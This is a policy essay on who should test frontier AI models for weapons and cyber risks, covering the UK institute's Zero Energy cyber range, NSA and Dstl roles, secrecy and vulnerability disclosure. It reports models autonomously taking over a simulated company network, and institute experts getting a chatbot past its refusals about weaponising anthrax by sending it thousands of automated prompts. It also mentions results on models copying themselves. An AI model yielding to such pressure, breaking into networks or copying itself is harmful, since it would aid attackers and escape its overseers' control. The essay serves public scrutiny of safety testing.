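AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) shows how much the institute is willing to publish about cyberattacks. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network in which staff put a model on one computer and see how far into the network it can get. According to the report, the institute built its recent ranges in consultation with NCSC. Designers of earlier ranges planted a route that a capable attacker could find, but Zero Energy has no planted route.

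The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate sections for office work, administration and research, and the model had to take control of the research section. The model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had no human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped to build the network and that NCSC helped to review its defences. NCSC's review matters because a success against weak defences would be less alarming.

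| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI made all three models. An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve runs is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the result, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The older model's failure also shows that the network was not simply open to anyone.

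The institute acknowledged the test's limits. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automatic security software but no human or AI watching for intruders and responding to them. One of Windows' stronger protections was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' systems, used no cloud services. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Real companies might therefore be harder to attack in some ways, though many are worse defended than Zero Energy.

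The institute did not measure uplift. It also did not try more elaborate software around the models, larger budgets or a human guide, any of which could have improved the results.

NCSC published a companion piece, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh warned that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. NCSC had therefore helped with the test and then used the result to support its own advice. This need not have distorted anything, and outsiders can form their own view from the published figures, but they cannot tell whether NCSC asked for changes to the report before it came out.

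### Chemistry and biology

Readers get much less information on chemical and biological weapons. In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax into a weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but complied after they used a program to send it thousands of prompts. The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. Readers can't tell whether the instructions would have worked, or whether they went beyond what a search engine would find. The institute would want an opinion on both questions from an organisation like Dstl.

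The institute publishes some figures on biology, such as those from its study of non-experts planning how to recreate a virus. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the institute has also found that models have become better at biology questions but still struggle to design a plasmid from start to finish. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes. Results like these are about general laboratory skills, so an outside biologist can discuss them without a security clearance, but has to guess how much they reveal about weapons.

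Even less information is public about the institute's work on chemistry. The institute told the New York Times that it had got AI systems to share instructions for making both chemical and biological weapons, but the article gave no chemical example. According to the AISI advert, the chemical and biological team writes its technical reports and briefings for decision-makers in government and "other trusted partners". The advert also offers staff opportunities to publish, so the work is not entirely closed.

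Part of this difference is justified. A company that reads about Zero Energy can improve its defences, and the institute can describe the result without handing over a working attack. A test question about biological weapons may itself be a hint, and no software update can protect everyone from such a weapon. This justifies withholding the questions and answers, but it is a weaker reason to withhold scores, numbers of attempts or the kinds of expert who marked the answers. Whether to name a model is harder to decide, because the name could lead an attacker to the one with the weakest safeguards, at least until the developer had repaired them.

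### What outsiders cannot find out

Anyone may ask for the terms of the Dstl partnership under the Freedom of Information Act. Both the institute's parent department and the Ministry of Defence, which Dstl is part of, must answer such requests. They can refuse on grounds of defence or national security, but must first weigh the public interest in releasing the information.

The Act does not apply to GCHQ, and it gives other public bodies an absolute exemption for information that came from GCHQ or relates to it. Because NCSC is part of GCHQ, officials could refuse to release its comments on a draft report, however strong the public interest.

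Parliament splits scrutiny of this work between three committees. The science committee has taken up AI safety, the defence committee covers Dstl, and the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members may see secret material, oversees GCHQ. The government has not said publicly how many of the institute's staff are on loan from the security agencies, or whether those agencies can delay or stop a publication, but a member of one of these committees could ask.

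## The case for relying on defence and intelligence agencies

Most people who test AI models for weapons risks accept that they need some help from the security agencies. Some think a civilian institute should run the tests, with the agencies as advisers. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who launched the TRAINS Taskforce, took this view in NIST's announcement, describing the civilian institute as leading by drawing together national security expertise from across government. British ministers founded the UK institute on a similar idea. Others think the security agencies should run the tests themselves, a view popular among national security officials in the Trump administration.

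Developers have also asked for the agencies' help. Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, told Axios in 2024 that the federal government had "unique expertise" for testing certain risks. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, called the agency "uniquely situated" for the work. Both spoke for organisations that gained from the partnership, so their statements alone are limited evidence.

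### Someone has to know the right answer

The reliability of a test depends on how accurately it is marked. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about making a weapon and gets 40 right. If the marker spots only a third of the 60 wrong answers, the model will seem to have got 80 right, and the institute will report double the true score. A marker who rejects correct answers because they look unfamiliar will underestimate the model's ability, which is more dangerous. People who have worked on real weapons, or on defences against them, should make fewer errors of both kinds.

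But besides knowing about weapons, testers need to know how to get the best out of a model, because a clumsy question can make a capable model look harmless. Weapons scientists have no special skill at this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) praises governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, but describes it as useful when paired with expertise in machine learning. The civilian institutes are strong in machine learning. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think the US centre has some of the best technical talent in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed several weaknesses that the UK institute found in their models.

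All this is compatible with the modest view that AI specialists and weapons specialists should work together, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that the agencies should take over.

### Some right answers are secret

Anthropic says that because nuclear weapons information is sensitive, a private company "acting alone" finds these risks hard to assess. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the Trump administration, argues more broadly that only the federal government can comprehensively assess AI systems for capabilities relevant to national security and coordinate classified threat assessments.

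Civilians can get security clearances too, as some of the UK institute's scientists must. Secrecy is therefore a reason to clear the testers, but not necessarily to have them work for a security agency. The America First Policy Institute itself wants Congress to give the civilian US centre more money and a firmer legal basis.

A civilian with a security clearance still depends on the cooperation of the agency that holds a secret, because that agency usually has a large say in who needs to know it. Reading secret files also doesn't give a physicist the judgement that weapon designers gain from years of practice, which a tester needs when a model suggests something that appears in no file. This seems decisive for nuclear weapons, because almost nobody can lawfully get that practice outside the weapons programmes. It is much less so in biology, since most of the relevant laboratory skills are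 also useful in medicine.

### Questions and results can be dangerous too

Published test questions and scores can give attackers hints. The questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well on the test without being any more capable.

A recent case involving encryption, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private, shows how a research result can be dangerous. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that at least three companies had told the NSA and the US centre that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, which some intelligence officials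 feared China could steal.

In early December 2026, the NSA published a warning and guidance for companies on upgrading their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though none that posed an immediate threat. The findings had been kept secret for months. Organisations can take years to replace their encryption, so publishing the details early would probably have helped attackers more than defenders. It counts in the NSA's favour that it warned the public, because it also breaks other countries' codes and so had a reason to keep quiet.

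However, the companies and the civilian centre also kept the secret, so an organisation doesn't have to be an intelligence agency to be discreet. Publishing also has benefits. In June 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo, administration officials told the US centre to pause its public reports amid concern that advanced models could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected. In a letter to two White House officials, he called the NSA's expertise critical but asked the administration to let the centre keep publishing as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). One of his reasons was that the centre's published tests of the Chinese DeepSeek models helped American businesses avoid insecure software.

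Someone still has to decide which details are safe to publish, and doing this well requires knowing what attackers lack. That is a good reason to show the security agencies a draft report but a poor reason to publish nothing, because an expert who can identify the dangerous details can also confirm that the rest is harmless.

### What attackers want, and where they fail

Threat modelling means working out who might attack, what they want and what they can already do. Intelligence agencies do this professionally, using evidence that no university has, such as intercepted messages.

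The agencies also have direct experience with cyberattacks. The NSA has been using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of American military networks. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the agency has also been evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. People who break into well-defended networks know which parts of the work are hard. They also have a use for a model that does it well, so the agency has a stake in the models it tests.

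Intelligence about weapons can be badly wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Defenders of relying on the agencies can fairly reply that testers need only a list of plausible routes to a weapon, so a false report would at most lead them to ask some unnecessary questions. But this reply doesn't apply to routes the agencies have missed.

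Past attackers are also an imperfect guide because they worked without AI. A novice who can keep asking a knowledgeable model questions may get past the steps where earlier groups failed, and fail at a different one. Some of the history is also public. After the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, outside researchers interviewed former members and published accounts of the group's failures with biological weapons. The agencies' knowledge is a very good starting point for a list of test questions, but testers should add to it.

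### Staff and computers

To work without the agencies, a civilian office would need its own cleared experts, approved buildings and computers that can run a frontier model in secret. The US centre has about $15 million this year, by Transformer's count, including half of a two-year loan. That is too little to build a secure laboratory for each kind of weapon. Federal pay rules also limit its salaries to about $250,000 a year, according to the America First Policy Institute, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000.

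The security agencies may not have everything they need. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times report that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for the chips that spy agencies needed to make full use of the latest AI models. The request was 600 times the US centre's funding for the year, so the agencies may soon be very well equipped, but it also shows that they were short of computing power in the spring. Staffing is another worry. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, points to a political purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 and the lack of a staffing plan in Trump's order on testing.

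Civilian testers can also borrow what they lack, as the US centre does through the TRAINS Taskforce. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests drawing on research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. But they work under contract to the defence department, so a civilian institute that used them would still be relying indirectly on the defence sector.

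### How the argument varies by weapon

The premises do not apply equally to every kind of weapon.

| Premise | Nuclear | Chemical and biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an expert can mark the answers | Yes | Yes, at the difficult steps | Often no, since the model either breaks in or fails |
| The right answers are secret | Most of those that matter | Some, mainly from intelligence and defence research | Some, such as software flaws that only an agency knows |
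| Publication is dangerous | Yes, indefinitely | Yes, indefinitely | Usually until someone fixes the flaw |
| Agencies know how attackers work | Yes, mainly from state programmes and smuggling | Yes, but from few attempts | Yes, from daily experience |
| Agencies have the staff and facilities | Yes | In part | Yes, though short of AI chips in early 2026 |

The danger of publication and the agencies' knowledge of attackers matter for every type of weapon, though to different degrees. The argument that the answers are secret is close to conclusive only for nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, the agencies' main advantage is practice, and good private security companies have some of it too. Chemical and biological weapons are the hardest to judge, because much depends on how many of the difficult steps outside scientists already understand.

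### Should the agencies run the tests?

In spring 2026 the Trump administration split over who should evaluate new models. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a proposal from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president. The office wanted a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. It was also discussing whether the Pentagon should lead safety tests of AI for use in federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that plans for an executive order later that spring appeared to favour the intelligence agencies.

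Advocates of a larger role for intelligence agencies got much of what they wanted. Under the order Trump signed in June, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that in October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new federal AI task force.

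Speed is the most practical argument for this arrangement. Under the June order, developers can choose to give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A civilian tester who spent a week arranging help from another agency would lose almost a quarter of a 30-day period. An agency with its own experts and computers could start at once and act on what it found, much as the NSA turned the companies' reports about encryption into advice.

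Supporters also want one organisation to be responsible. If all the agencies in TRAINS missed a danger, it would be hard to tell whose fault it was. A civilian centre may also be easy to ignore. Transformer reports that the US centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government blocked it, but that presidential advisers and business leaders had much more influence on the decision. Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the energy, defence or state department because they worry that the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety.

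The remaining argument is that results are safer with people who routinely protect secrets from foreign spies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents the June order partly as a way to protect American technology from adversaries, with classified tests and "secure early access" to models. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models.

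VandeHei's claim is plausible for hacking and codebreaking. But the NSA is not a nuclear weapons or biology laboratory, and a new frontier model may need testing for every kind of weapon. If the NSA led on cyberattacks and the NNSA on nuclear weapons, someone would still have to coordinate them and find a third organisation for chemistry and biology, so the single chain of responsibility would exist only within each subject.

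An agency can see a model early without running the tests. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access. He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department. Britain already has a similar arrangement. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through the UK institute.

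Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it, while nobody outside the process has the technical knowledge to catch a mistake. Liu would bring in the government-funded research centres as assessors and leave the final decision to cleared agencies. People who want the agencies in charge could accept this and give up little besides the extra time it would take.

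Commerce officials warned that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as weaponised. So far there is little sign that companies have stopped cooperating. They took their encryption findings to the NSA as well as to the civilian centre, and in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with frontier developers. This doesn't show that the companies are happy with the arrangement. In June OpenAI had proposed that a stronger civilian centre should be the government's premier institution for the work, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that reviewed the proposal. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and a company in that position may not feel free to refuse to cooperate.

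Researchers have mostly asked the security agencies for something narrower. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people using them, has urged the defence department and intelligence agencies to use their existing testing systems to check whether models are reliable and controllable. Apollo's proposal makes sense for AI the agencies use themselves, but it has little bearing on who should test whether a public chatbot would help a terrorist.

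### New targets for spies

Bringing AI companies and weapons laboratories closer together could be dangerous. Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies makes this argument about joint scientific research in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. The laboratories keep classified nuclear systems on separate networks, but much of the work around them, including training AI models and using shared cloud tools, takes place on less restricted computers. If AI companies work on those computers too, a spy who breaks in to steal a company's secrets could also obtain information related to nuclear weapons.

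Sharing data with more organisations also gives spies more places to steal it from. They can attack a partner with weaker security instead of a well-defended laboratory. Wentz gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach valuable data.

Wentz's most worrying point is that a government may not be able to tell whether an intruder near its nuclear laboratories is trying to steal AI technology or helping another state prepare to attack its weapons. The government might then retaliate much more harshly than it would over ordinary commercial spying. Wentz acknowledges that this risk could also deter some spies. Wentz also thinks the partnerships benefit defence, and wants to make them more secure rather than end them.

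Model testing is less exposed than the research Wentz had in mind because it requires much less sharing, as the NNSA's tests of Claude showed. But it still creates some new targets for theft. A model with its safeguards reduced for testing would be more useful to an attacker than the public version, and the test questions and the model's answers would also be worth stealing.

The usual reply is that the security agencies are better at protecting such things than anyone else. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered these agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. They are probably better at it than a small civilian office would be, but they have had serious failures. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to have come from the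 NSA. Within weeks, criminals or spies had used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Whoever runs the tests could reduce the risk by keeping as few copies of a model as possible and deleting them afterwards.

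## The case for testers independent of the security agencies

Critics of these partnerships mostly accept that weapons scientists and intelligence officers know things that testers need, but they worry about the agencies' other aims. An agency that protects computer networks may also break into them, and one that helps to test a model may intend to use it. Testers who rely on such a partner could gradually come to share its priorities without anyone ordering them to.

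### Independent of whom?

A tester is independent if it can choose what to test, reach a finding and publish it without direction from a body with a stake in the result. Developers want to sell their models, the government of the day may want economic growth or good news, and the security agencies have their own interests.

A tester can be independent of the developer, the government or the security agencies without being independent of all three. Congress funds the NNSA, so the agency doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it answers to the president and is itself a security agency. No minister or general can tell university biologists what to write when they test a model under contract to its developer, but the company might. A civilian office in a trade ministry could have no contact with the military or intelligence agencies and still need a minister's permission to publish.

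*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that some countries have put their institutes inside government departments, while others have made them independent of government. The UK institute is inside a department. The government also made the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* states that Leung reports directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. According to the official biography *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, one senior official in the science department was responsible for both the institute and "AI opportunities". The institute would still have these ties to the government if it cut every link with GCHQ and Dstl.

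### A narrower range of risks

The UK institute's scope has narrowed since 2023, and critics think its remaining work reflects the security agencies' priorities. Rost counts two changes of mandate in 15 months, which moved the institute from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). Ministers had created the institute without legislation, so they could change its purpose without asking Parliament. Rost argues that removing bias, discrimination and wider social harms from its remit raises questions about whose concerns the institute serves.

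The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift of the same kind in American policy, from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to protecting AI from threats like cyberattacks. *Position* (2026), a paper on what tests can prove about safety, also points to the international AI summits, whose theme changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. It argues that these changes had separate causes but together drew public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release.

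This is good evidence that the range narrowed, but weak evidence that the security agencies caused it. Defence laboratories don't choose the themes of summits. In Britain, ministers announced the Dstl partnership and the institute's new name on the same day, which suggests that one political decision produced both. Ministers also had other reasons to drop the word "safety". Three days before the announcement, the American vice president, JD Vance, had told the Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

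Defenders of the institute can also point to its work on loss of control, the risk that people will no longer be able to direct or stop an AI system. This is not really traditional work for Dstl or GCHQ. Rost reports that the institute published results showing that models succeeded more than 60% of the time on test tasks related to copying themselves, though it thought they were unlikely to copy themselves in the real world under current conditions.

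Such work rebuts the charge that the security label reduced the institute to weapons and hacking, but not the complaint about bias. A list of published subjects also does not show whether staff considered a test and then dropped it because a partner was unenthusiastic.

### Staff who come from the agencies and go back

Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to become the UK institute's interim director in autumn 2025. Transformer wrote in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that the appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its ties with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a step towards defence and away from safety. Within a year Beaumont was returning to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new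 executives to top team* (2026).

A director who expects to return to an agency has a reason not to embarrass it. An agency background could also influence a director unintentionally, since people who have spent years in intelligence may find some questions more important than others. But critics have no example of a finding that Beaumont softened or suppressed. Under Beaumont, the institute published its results on Claude Mythos Preview within six days. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) openly described a mission that had "sharpened".

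An institute that refused to hire from the agencies would lose the people best able to question the agencies' advice. A former weapons scientist can tell when Dstl is being too cautious, which a machine learning researcher probably can't do. Permanent transfers would keep most of this benefit and remove the incentive to please a future employer. The institute would still have staff with ties to industry, such as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to work at OpenAI.

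### Partners who can withdraw

Ministers have published no terms that oblige Dstl to keep helping the institute. If a report annoyed Dstl, its scientists could say they were too busy to help with the next test, and the institute might have nobody else to mark the answers. The institute's staff can foresee this without Dstl making a threat.

Developers have the same power. Rost rated the institute on six aspects of good governance, and its only "failing" mark was for the power to correct or stop AI systems. The institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, change it or delay its release. If a company refuses access, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the facts behind this one are hard to dispute. The institute's dependence on developers is better documented than its dependence on Dstl, and a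 complete break with the security agencies could deepen its dependence on developers by removing one of their reasons to cooperate.

Supporters of the security focus reply that it brought money and access. The evidence on money is mixed. The British government had already committed £100 million to the institute's predecessor in 2023, when ministers still talked mainly about safety. The US centre also turned towards security in 2025 and still gets only $10 million a year. The new names more plausibly helped both bodies survive under governments that had lost interest in "safety", though nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

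The argument about access is somewhat better. Companies gave the UK's AI Security Institute models to test before it took that name, so access did not depend on the name. But a company with a model good at hacking has an obvious reason to want GCHQ's advice, and the institute offers a civilian route to it. The institute could also become less dependent on the agencies by using some of its research grant budget of more than £15 million to pay for second opinions from outside scientists.

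### Secrecy that hides mistakes

Secrecy makes every other kind of influence harder to detect, and it hides honest errors too. The UK institute disclosed the setup mistake in its Zero Energy test, so readers could allow for it. If the test had been classified, an outside expert could not have found the mistake or known to discount the result.

Under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop the classified test on which the NSA director bases decisions. Merve Hickok, who leads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects mainly to the secrecy. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) writes that outsiders will not know what the threshold is, how the agencies set it or whether they apply it consistently.

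Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Hickok also sees no way to get the criteria or results through a freedom of information request. By contrast, regulators of medicines and cars publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. Hickok adds that very few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

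The criticism is largely right about the public, but some other outsiders may learn the results. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Congress's intelligence committees can also question the NSA in secret, whether or not the order requires a report. Neither helps a hospital or a small software company find out how dangerous a model is.

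Hickok accepts that the secrecy has a purpose. If adversaries had the test, they could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But, as with the UK institute's biology tests, this is a much stronger reason to hide the tasks than to hide totals such as how many models the NSA has assessed and how many passed the threshold.

Hickok would have preferred a public standard run through the US centre, which already had agreements with developers. Moving the tests out of the NSA would make openness easier but would not guarantee it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Hickok also notes that, within days of the order, news came that the administration had asked the centre to stop publishing its reports.

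### Partners who are also customers

Some security agencies want to use the models they help to assess. Under NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days after the order, the national security agencies must work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. In April, Axios reported that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview while its parent department, the Pentagon, was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". British agencies have similar interests. Beaumont's work at GCHQ included speeding up the adoption of AI as well as understanding its threats, according to the official biography *Interim Director*.

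It is hard to predict which way this would bias a result. An agency may be tempted to overlook a model's faults if it wants to start using the model, or to exaggerate the danger of a public release if it wants to keep a powerful hacking tool to itself. An honest tester would have to resist both temptations, and outsiders who saw only the final decision could not tell whether it had.

The AI Now Institute raised the first danger when Britain announced the Dstl partnership. In its statement, Heidy Khlaaf saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier models for defence. Khlaaf warned of superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" that would lead to these systems being judged safe too early. The models can themselves have security weaknesses, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf partly welcomed the change, because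 Britain's institute might now investigate these risks.

The statement called for independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships", meaning independence from developers. It did not call for the institute to break with Dstl. If anything, Khlaaf was concerned that Dstl and the rest of the defence ministry would get bad advice about what they were buying.

Khlaaf and Myers West raise a related objection, that AI companies want to replace traditional safety assessments of defence systems with broad tests of capability. These tests measure what a model can do, so a model could score very well on them and still be unfit for choosing targets. An engineer assessing a weapons system needs to know how often it will fail in a particular use and what happens when it does.

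Defenders of the agencies can argue that being a customer gives an agency a strong reason to look for faults that would hurt it, such as unreliable answers or leaks of secret data. A navy that buys a faulty model may lose a ship. But being a customer doesn't give an agency the same reason to look for dangers to other people, because it can use a model safely internally even if the public version would help a terrorist. An agency's satisfaction with a model is therefore little evidence that the model is safe for the public.

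### Software flaws worth keeping secret

Signals intelligence agencies have a further conflict of interest. They often break into foreign computers through zero-day flaws, weaknesses that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Computers at home usually have the same flaws. Reporting a flaw to the maker helps protect everyone who uses the software, including the agency's targets, so the agency has a reason to keep the flaw secret even though this leaves everyone exposed.

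Tests of AI models can turn up such flaws. Suppose a tester asks a new model to examine a common email program, and the model finds a way in that nobody knew about. A civilian tester would normally tell the maker. The NSA might want to use the flaw to read a foreign ministry's email before the maker is told. It might also want the test report to leave out the result, because publishing it would prompt other people to look for the flaw.

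The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that discovers an unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat normally tells the other agencies within one working day, and they have five more working days to say whether the flaw affects their work. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations against how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely others are to find it.

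If they disagree, the case goes to a review board chaired from the White House. The board includes the NSA and the CIA, but also civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and State. If the board can't reach agreement, it votes, and a dissatisfied agency can appeal to the National Security Council. Once a year, the board reviews each flaw it has kept.

The process has kept some real checks on the NSA, but outsiders can't judge how well it works. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, reports that 39 flaws were disclosed in the 2023 financial year. Ten of these were reconsidered cases from earlier years, so the government had presumably kept them secret for a time. The intelligence agencies do not collect figures on how many of the 39 were later fixed. The public appendix doesn't give the number of flaws they kept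 secret, so the 39 could be nearly all of the flaws they found or a small fraction.

Some flaws never reach the board because loopholes allow the government to withhold them from review, and Congress learns how many only from a classified report, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The process also has a weak legal basis. When the White House published the rules, policy analyst Andi Wilson said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that they were "policy not law" and that any administration could change them "with the stroke of a pen".

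The NSA can point to a better record of disclosing software flaws than its critics might expect. In 2015 it said that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, though it did not say whether it had used them first. Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous. But the NSA had reportedly used the flaw behind the WannaCry attack for more than five years before it warned Microsoft.

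AI could ease this conflict or worsen it. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery of flaws could leave governments with fewer secret ways into computer systems. Once anyone with a good model can find a flaw, an agency gains little by keeping it secret and should be more willing to report it. But an agency that gets a new model weeks before everyone else may briefly be the only one able to find a given flaw, which makes secrecy more tempting.

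The 30 days of early access under Trump's order could give the NSA such a period. The access comes with "appropriate" restrictions on use, but the order does not rule out using the model to look for flaws to exploit. It also does not mention the equities process, which presumably still applies.

The order also set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Treasury leads it and consults the NSA. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first. If Gold Eagle works, it should push the government towards disclosure. The order leaves open whether the NSA could ask it to withhold a repair.

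This is the best argument against having a signals intelligence agency run cyber tests, but it applies much less to tests for other weapons. The NNSA and Dstl gain nothing if a private citizen learns to build a nuclear device or a nerve agent. A civilian tester would also have more freedom under the current rules, because the equities process exempts flaws that researchers find and intend to disclose quickly.

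### Every government tester has a government

A sceptic could say that separating civilian testers from the intelligence agencies makes little difference, because both are part of the same government. The president appoints the heads of both the Commerce Department and the NSA. If a president wants a result kept quiet, it hardly matters which agency employs the testers.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) provides a good deal of evidence for this view, although it argues for more independence. It reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The order did not say who would have the final word if testers and a developer disagreed, or what would happen if the 30 days ran out. Developers could in theory ignore the government's concerns, but the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic had shown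 that the government might penalise them for it.

The Brennan Center also worries about people outside the agencies. David Sacks, who had left as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly helped to delay the order and dropped his objections after officials cut the testing period from 90 days to 30. AI companies that had donated to Trump or his projects were lobbying for exemptions. In June the Commerce Department, a civilian body, suddenly ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models.

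These are mostly complaints about independence from the government of the day, and the sceptic is right that moving the tests from the NSA to a civilian office would not resolve them. But departments of the same government can still have different interests. The equities process depends on this, since it includes Commerce and Treasury alongside the NSA so that someone will represent the software's users.

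States can also create bodies that ministers do not control. The Brennan Center argues that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models. Britain already has an independent body for auditing public spending, the National Audit Office. Its head serves a single ten-year term, and ministers need the agreement of both Houses of Parliament to end it early. The directors of the UK institute have no comparable protection, because no law established the institute.

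## The case for keeping the ties under civilian control and public rules

Several reform proposals would give security agencies a role in the tests without putting them in charge. A civilian body would choose the tests, answer for the findings and publish as much as it safely could, while weapons scientists and intelligence officers advised it under public rules. Supporters think the expertise is worth having and that good rules can limit the agencies' influence.

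Rules limit some kinds of influence better than others. Even if a law stops an agency from blocking a report, an institute's director may still admire the agency or hope to work there.

### Senator Budd's request

Ted Budd, the Republican senator who objected to the pause in the US centre's public reports, asked for a modest version of this in June 2026. His letter, published in full in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2026), went to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Reuters reported that the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre that spring, so Budd was probably writing to the people who could grant his request.

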